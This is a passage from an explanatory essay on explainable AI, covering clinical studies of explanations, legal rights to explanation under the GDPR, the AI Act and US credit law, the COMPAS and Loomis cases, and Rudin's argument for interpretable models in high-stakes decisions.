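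Later research on medical images also offers little evidence that explanations make clinicians more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and saliency maps made with SmoothGrad. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

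Other studies in the review measured opinions instead of accuracy. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as trustworthy and easy to understand. In another study, researchers randomly gave each of 118 people one of three kinds of explanation: LIME, another attribution method, or counterfactual explanations, which were altered pictures. The counterfactual group scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two, but the participants were not medical experts. Clinicians' trust is a poor measure of success, because the biased model in Jabbour's experiment did harm only when clinicians trusted it.

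Some studies have found that explanations improve accuracy. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have earned a perfect score. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more demanding test, in which doctors examine six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and receive both safe and unsafe recommendations.

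Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases. A control group of 24 had no AI advice, while the others received a language model's advice as a standard answer, a *differential diagnosis* (a list of possible conditions), or a chain of thought. Comparing the three advised groups can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. It cannot show whether the chain of thought was faithful, because a doctor may benefit from medical reasoning that the model did not use.

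### The case against explaining individual decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on current methods to explain AI's decisions about individual patients, because these methods can fail in ways that cause problems for those decisions. Supporters expect explanations to make AI's decisions transparent and help health workers trust it. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing on data from inside and outside the hospital as a more direct way to achieve these goals. They also caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

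A heatmap might highlight the same part of a lung whether the network had responded to an infection or to a wire on the patient's chest, and a doctor would probably find the map reassuring either way. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who say post hoc explanation produces "ersatz understanding" because the opaque model still makes the decision while users wrongly believe they understand it better.

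The experiments on clinicians mostly support this criticism. Testing could also have caught the fault that the clinicians missed, without anyone having to interpret a heatmap. A hospital that checked the age-biased model separately on patients over 80 would have found that it wrongly predicted pneumonia in many of them.

DeGrave and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their evidence concerns a different task. They used explanations to form hypotheses about a model before anyone relied on it, then confirmed some of those hypotheses by altering images. Someone could accept that use of explanations and still agree with Ghassemi and colleagues that a heatmap is a poor guide to an individual patient's diagnosis.

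Explanation methods also differ greatly, so the failure of heatmaps does not show that every method fails. Cinà and colleagues (2025) appraise seven arguments in this debate and cite the variety of methods as one reason it has no simple answer. Still, people who want to use a particular method at the bedside need evidence that it helps clinicians there.

The asthma case is a harder problem for anyone who would rely on testing alone, because past records could not show what would happen to asthmatic patients if hospitals sent them home. The researchers wanted to run a clinical trial, which could have shown this. But a faulty network might have sent high-risk patients home during the trial, so someone had to find the pattern before it began.

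## What the law requires to be explained

An applicant refused credit by a bank's neural network may have a legal right to know why, even if tests show that the network is accurate overall. In the European Union, data protection law can entitle her to an explanation of how a company used her data. In the United States, lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. An explanation that misdescribes the decision would not satisfy either law, even if it were convincing.

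### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

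Neither article contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 does, but it belongs to the preamble, which helps courts interpret the GDPR and does not create rights by itself. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) predicts that the law will create such a right in practice. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) disagrees, arguing that Article 15 covers how a system works in general, not the reasons for a particular decision. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) replies that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

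### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when a bank relies on another company's score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

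The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise the woman might get no explanation, since SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not have the information. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score counts as a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders depend on it. A score that loan officers treat as one factor among many may therefore fall outside the ruling.

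The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

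An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

The CJEU, by contrast, recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of its result. The company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to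 the regulator or court, which decides how much CK can see.

This largely settles the academic dispute for decisions covered by Article 22, but it leaves a technical problem. An explanation must be both faithful to what the company did and short enough to understand. As Søgaard argues, a short account of a large network has to leave something out, and the court did not say how much error is acceptable.

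The court did suggest that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A regulator with access to the network could easily check such an explanation, but the explanation would not fully describe how the network works, since networks that work differently, like the two XOR networks, can have the same counterfactuals. If courts accept counterfactuals anyway, lenders can comply without solving the problem of opacity.

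### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that supply *high-risk* systems and those that use them. The high-risk uses in Annex III include credit scoring, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and helping judges apply the law, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

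Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. When a bank buys a scoring network, this duty benefits the bank, not the loan applicant. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the applicant has a separate right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on a system's output even if a loan officer makes the final choice, so it can apply where Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

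The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, delayed many of these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for Annex III systems, including those in Article 13, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

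A transitional rule could further delay the right to an explanation under Article 86. For most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an older scoring network unchanged might therefore never have to give these explanations, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

From 2 August 2028, Article 13 will apply to medical devices classified as high-risk under Annex I. Article 86 covers only Annex III, so it gives patients no right to an explanation of a decision based on such a device. In 2024 the US, Canadian and British regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". A manufacturer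 could follow the principles without explaining individual predictions, an approach close to the one Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

### Credit refusals and sentencing in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a US lender that refuses consumer credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear to her. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

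In a 2022 circular, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that under these rules a lender could not use a model if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not choose a reason from the Bureau's sample form unless it reflected the real one. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

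US law can demand much less explanation when a decision concerns someone's liberty. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's owner would not disclose how it weighed the factors behind the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

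The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the scores, and that the scores had not determined his sentence. But it required future reports containing such scores to include a warning to judges that the company kept its method secret and that studies had raised concerns about how the program classified minority offenders. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. These limits give defendants some protection, but not an explanation of why they received a high score.

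### One refused loan under three laws

The applicant from the section on attribution has a low income and lives in postcode A. The bank's network refuses her a loan, but it would have approved her with either a higher income or an address in postcode B.

| Law | What the bank would have to tell her |
|---|---|
| GDPR, if the refusal is automated | That it used her income and postcode, and how they led to the refusal, for example by saying what change would have reversed it |
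| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | What role the network played and the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made it |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, such as "income", but not how they affected the result |

The reasons a bank lists under US law can depend on which group it compares the applicant with. For ordinary credit scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B lets lenders identify the main reasons by comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The bank could do the same for its network by using these groups as baselines for SHAP. With all applicants as the baseline, her income and postcode both raise her risk, so the bank would probably list both. The approved applicants closest to the limit also live in postcode A but have higher incomes, so if the bank compared her with them, it might list only income.

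Yet her postcode was just as decisive, and knowing about it could matter more to her, because lenders can use postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity. The GDPR explanation would show that the bank used her postcode, whichever baseline it chose. The US notice might leave it out, although the bank would then risk breaking the rule against omitting a principal reason.

### A cause is not a justification

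The explanations in the table mainly give *causes*, the factors that led to a decision. A *justification* is a reason why the decision is right under the rules that apply to it. "You live in postcode A" may accurately explain why the network refused the loan, but it does not show that the refusal was fair or lawful. A loan officer might also find a good reason for the refusal that the network never used.

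Some laws require a justification as well. German law, quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, allows a company to use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method. It also forbids scores based only on addresses. A faithful explanation can show a regulator that the network relied on postcodes, but the regulator needs other evidence to judge whether using them was justified. The independent reasons required in *Loomis* likewise serve to justify the sentence, not to explain what caused the score.

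The difference between a network's accuracy and the legal justification for a decision is clearest when the law lists the conditions for that decision. If a benefit is only for people aged 60 or over, an official cannot justify paying it to a 40-year-old by pointing out that the network is right 99% of the time.

### Accurate decisions on the wrong grounds

Trevor Bench-Capon tested in 1993 whether networks would learn such conditions from examples. He invented a welfare benefit that helped pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. To qualify, an applicant had to meet six conditions:

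- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have less than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient.

The networks were right in about 99% of ordinary test cases, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). Each artificial applicant had 12 relevant and 52 irrelevant characteristics, and half of the applicants qualified.

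High accuracy was possible because ineligible applicants usually failed several conditions, 4.1 on average in the original data. A program that checked only four of the six conditions could still classify 98.95% of cases correctly. Steging and colleagues therefore also used *near misses*, applicants who failed exactly one condition. Two further tests varied only the characteristics relevant to age or distance, with every other condition met. The table shows typical accuracies.

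| Training data | Ordinary cases | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases with near misses | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases with near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

In the first row, the networks did about as well on the distance test as a program that approved everyone. Training them on a larger amount of ordinary data raised their accuracy on ordinary cases to 99.8%, but they still made many mistakes about age and distance. Including near misses in the training data helped much more, because the networks could no longer reject most ineligible applicants by checking the other conditions.

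Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with real legal rules. Under Dutch tort law, someone who causes damage must pay for it only if several conditions hold. One is *imputability*, meaning the person was at fault or is answerable for the act under the law or common opinion. The researchers described each case by ten yes-or-no facts. This gives 1,024 possible cases, and the law imposes a duty to pay in 112 of them.

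Networks trained on examples covering all the possible cases learned the rules perfectly or almost perfectly. Others trained on only 500 examples, covering about a third of the possible cases, were still 98 to 99% accurate on ordinary tests. But a network that ignored imputability completely would still be about 99% accurate on a test where half the cases involve a duty to pay, because imputability is the only missing condition in just 16 of the 912 cases with no duty to pay.

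On a separate test of imputability, the networks trained on 500 examples were 91 to 94% accurate, while always finding a duty to pay would have been 87.5% accurate. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks wrongly found such a duty in 87.5% of cases without imputability, but their accuracy figures imply a lower share, between about 48% and 72%. Even at the lower share, the networks often found a duty to pay for damage that was not legally imputable to the person.

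If the network ignored the condition of imputability in one of these decisions, a faithful explanation would leave it out, and a lawyer could see that the decision lacked a legal basis. A chatbot asked to explain the same decision might add the missing condition because legal arguments normally include it. The explanation would then sound like a better justification but misstate why the network made the decision.

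Testing each condition separately can reveal the flaw without explaining how the network works internally. But someone has to know the conditions and write suitable test cases. These experiments also used artificial data in which every relevant fact was already settled, whereas in real cases people often dispute whether a condition such as fault applies. In lending, no law lists exactly which borrowers will repay, so a regulator cannot test a credit model against a complete set of correct reasons.

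## Whether high-stakes decisions need an interpretable model

A regulator who cannot test a lender's network against a complete set of correct reasons could instead require the lender to use a model that people can understand. Whether this would be a good rule depends partly on how much accuracy the lender would lose. It also depends on whether good test results can justify using an opaque model, as some philosophers think, or whether people deserve reasons however accurate the model is, as others think.

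### The argument for replacing black boxes

The best-known defence of such a rule comes from a computer scientist, Cynthia Rudin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then explaining it with a post hoc method. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model is unfaithful in at least some cases.
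2. People who rely on the explanation cannot tell which cases those are.
3. For high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Therefore, people should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin supports the first premise by pointing out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but name the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores from COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal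 history. A formula that includes race could then imitate COMPAS without describing how it works.

This reasoning applies better to explanations that imitate a whole model than to explanations of single decisions. A counterfactual explanation, such as that an applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, can be exactly true. Rudin objects that such statements do not help an official allow for facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for this themselves, and she thinks many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. With a readable model, they could see what was missing. But her objection shows that a counterfactual explanation is incomplete, not that it is false, so the first premise is too strong.

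The third premise matters more. If readable models were much less accurate, a hospital or court might reasonably put up with imperfect explanations.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether a defendant's parents have ever been sent to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares COMPAS with CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of:

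share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces errors by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. With 100 conditions to choose from and up to five rules, there are about 9.1 billion. Keeping only the best ordering of each set of conditions cuts this to about 390 million, and CORELS uses further shortcuts to prove that no other list does better. In most of the ten training sets, it produced this list or one very like it:

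- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

On the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy typically varied by about two points between test sets, so the difference is negligible. Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right for the 54% who faced none.

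Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS. The inputs were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

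A model with few inputs also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin supposes that staff mistype 1% of entries. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

However, COMPAS is a poor test of whether neural networks are worth their opacity, because it is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published the details. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire had little advantage over three rules. Rudin also cites research that is more relevant to neural networks, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

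Readable rules do not guarantee equal treatment either. None of the best rule lists CORELS produced used race, even when it was available as an input. But like COMPAS, the lists wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Anyone who reads the lists can see that age, sex and prior offences produce this difference, and can argue about whether a court should use them.

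### When more information helps

The Broward County data contain little information about each person, which may be why two inputs were enough. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and extended it to other data. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges often cannot find out. Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback from some participants. The table shows how often each method was right for two kinds of prediction in Broward County.

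| Prediction | Share who reoffended | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

For violent crime, predicting that nobody would reoffend would also be right 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In one state's data, with 15 facts about each person, participants without feedback ranked 58% of those who later returned to prison in the riskiest half. The figure was 74% for LSI-R, an existing risk assessment tool, and 80% for a logistic regression.

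Extra information helped the statistical model more than it helped people, so two inputs will not always be enough. But a logistic regression with 15 familiar inputs is fairly readable, and these results give no reason to prefer a neural network. Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) found that machine learning models predicted reoffending by young people in Catalonia slightly better than SAVRY, a structured framework for professionals. The results improved with more data or more inputs. SAVRY is not a readable model fitted to the same data, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy such a model would lose.

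### Tables, images and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy is well supported for tabular data with meaningful inputs. The additive pneumonia model described in the section on medicine was about as accurate as random forests. In a 2018 contest run by the credit scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models were as accurate as black boxes on the contest's data, and that one from her team won a prize.

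An interpretable model can even increase accuracy, because it helps people notice faults in the data. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. When the data were left unchanged, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again improved accuracy significantly.

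She uses the idea of a *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best, to explain why accurate readable models might be common. If many different models do well on the data, at least one of them is probably simple. This does not guarantee that an accurate readable model exists, and finding one can take a lot of expertise and computation.

A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for the person who receives the decision. For three of the ten training sets, CORELS found a list with an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get "new charge" from that list and "no new charge" from the usual one, though the training sets overlapped heavily. He could read the rule that decided his case, but it would be hard to justify using that list instead of the other. He and his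 lawyer could at least see the conflict, which would be much harder to spot between two neural networks.

Images are harder because individual pixels have no useful meaning. Rudin describes networks with a *prototype layer*, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might find that the bird's head resembles the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in one training picture and its throat resembles the throat in another. It then uses a weighted sum of these similarities to choose a species. The comparisons are part of the network's actual computation, and these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

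But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person may not know what two matching patches have in common. Mann and colleagues suggest that models designed to be explainable may be the best way to avoid foreign representations in high-stakes uses. A prototype network only partly achieves this. A doctor would probably notice if it matched the metal marker on a chest X-ray to other markers, but if it recognised the hospital from subtle differences across the whole picture, the matching patches might look like ordinary lung. Rudin's evidence comes from pictures of birds, so it does not show that prototypes would preserve accuracy on medical images.

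None of these methods can replace a chatbot. Doctors can use a rule list to decide whether to refer a patient, but it cannot write an answer to an open question. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but most of the uses she lists, such as energy reliability and financial risk, involve predicting a defined outcome.

### Reliability as a justification

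Where no readable model is accurate enough, people may have good reason to rely on an opaque one. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that opaque decisions are already common in medicine. Doctors have prescribed both aspirin and lithium without knowing exactly how they worked. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified results can matter more than an explanation of how they come about. Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly hold that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its results, even if nobody can follow its computations.

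One objection to trusting a model for its reliability is that reliability is measured on past cases, and the next patient may be different. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 10,000 test patients, but only 50 of the 100 who have a rare condition. If nobody checked that group separately, a doctor treating a patient with the condition would have no reason to expect an accuracy of 50% rather than 95%.

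Conditions can also change suddenly, as they did during California's wildfires in 2018. Google was showing air quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter. Rudin reports that the company's machine learning model rated the air as good and "ideal" for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. The company kept the model secret, so outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong.

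Defenders of reliability can reply that a system is reliable only for a particular use, so good results in ordinary weather were never evidence of how it would perform during wildfires. Durán and Jongsma also consider evidence beyond a single accuracy figure, such as how robust a system is and how well it has worked in practice. They accept that a reliable result does not by itself justify treatment, and that the doctor still has to decide what is best for the patient.

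These replies answer part of the objection, but they require much more evidence than many systems have. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, noted that most studies comparing AI with clinicians had serious methodological flaws and that few promising results had been clinically validated. The comparison with drugs is strongest for a model tested in a trial where doctors used it to treat patients. A test on old records is weaker evidence because the records may reflect treatment that the model's advice would change, as the asthma case showed. A doctor deciding whether her patient is an exception also needs to know which facts the model has already taken into account.

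Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve that goal by other means. ProPublica, for example, checked COMPAS for discrimination without access to its formula, by comparing the scores with what defendants later did. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. That test did not require an interpretable model, but to estimate what the scores depended on, ProPublica had to use its own approximation, which Rudin disputes. Outsiders can therefore discover a harmful pattern without knowing its cause, though they may need to know the cause to decide how to fix it.

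### Reasons owed to the person

Some philosophers think people need reasons for decisions even when the system making them is very accurate. Bram Vaassen (2022), for instance, argues that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy, because people who do not know what life-changing decisions depend on cannot plan effectively. A refused borrower who learns that her debts were the problem can pay some of them off, but if she learns only that the bank's network is right 95% of the time, she won't know what to change.

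This argument is weaker when the person could not change the relevant facts. A patient cannot alter the shadow on her X-ray, and a 19-year-old man cannot change the age and sex that lead the rule list to predict a new charge. The argument also does not always require an interpretable model, because a correct counterfactual could give the borrower what she needs.

But people also have an interest in contesting mistakes. A defendant cannot tell whether a typing error affected his score if he does not know which answers counted. AI systems may also come to decide who gets which medical treatment, and Sparrow and Hatherley think that using black boxes for this raises questions of procedural justice and respect for persons. An insurer that refuses someone an operation might be right about the average patient like her and still treat her unfairly if it gives her no way to challenge the decision.

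### Compared with human judgment

People are opaque too, so these demands may be unfair to machines. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose previous patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes in with breathing trouble at night, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He suspects that his eyebrows influenced her and complains to the health authorities. Mary may be unaware of the bias, so asking her will not settle whether he is right. Nobody can inspect the computations in her brain, whereas engineers could in principle print out every step of a network's calculation.

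Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent people are. They think the kind of reasons people give each other should be enough for algorithms too. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that in some situations a double standard is justified and algorithms should be more transparent than people.

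There are at least two good reasons to ask more of a program than of a person. First, a program is easier to test. Engineers can change the eyebrows in a photograph and run the network again, but Eric cannot have Mary diagnose him again with no memory of his face. Second, a single flaw in a program could affect a very large number of people in the same way. Mary's bias affects her own patients, whereas courts had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth.

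The comparison with people also leaves out readable models. Even if a network is no more opaque than a judge, a court could use a readable model that is less opaque than either. The opacity of judges is therefore a reason to accept a network only where no readable model performs about as well.

### A screening tool, a sentencing score and a chatbot

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for an eye disease that 500 of them have. An opaque network finds 95% of the cases and an interpretable model finds 90%, with the same number of false alarms. The interpretable model would therefore miss 50 cases instead of 25. An eye doctor examines everyone the program flags, so she can correct the false alarms without knowing what caused them. If the clinic has tested the network on its own patients and cameras, including the groups most likely to differ, using it seems justified. Rudin's strictest proposal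 would allow this, because it bans a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. That would show the clinic whether the network's 25-case advantage is real or exists only because nobody tried to build a good interpretable model.

In sentencing, by contrast, the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model. On the Broward County data, three rules were as accurate as COMPAS, and both methods were wrong about a third of the time. A false alarm cannot be corrected later, because a man who stays in prison cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. He also has a strong claim to know the grounds for a decision about his liberty. These are strong reasons to prefer a readable score to an opaque one, but a court that can read the score may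 decide not to use it at all. The first rule predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences, and a judge could reasonably refuse to hold a defendant's age and sex against him.

No interpretable model can replace a chatbot that gives medical advice, and the chatbot's reliability is harder to establish than the screening tool's. Patients can ask about anything, and a small change in wording may change the answer, so a good average score on test questions is limited evidence that the next answer will be right. The chatbot can give reasons for its advice, but they may not be the ones that produced it. A hospital can still rely less on the chatbot. The chatbot could collect a patient's symptoms, a nurse could check them with her, and the hospital could then use an interpretable score to decide how urgently she needs to be seen. If she asks whether two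 medicines are safe together, the chatbot could show her the relevant entry in a drug database, which a pharmacist can check without knowing how the chatbot found it.
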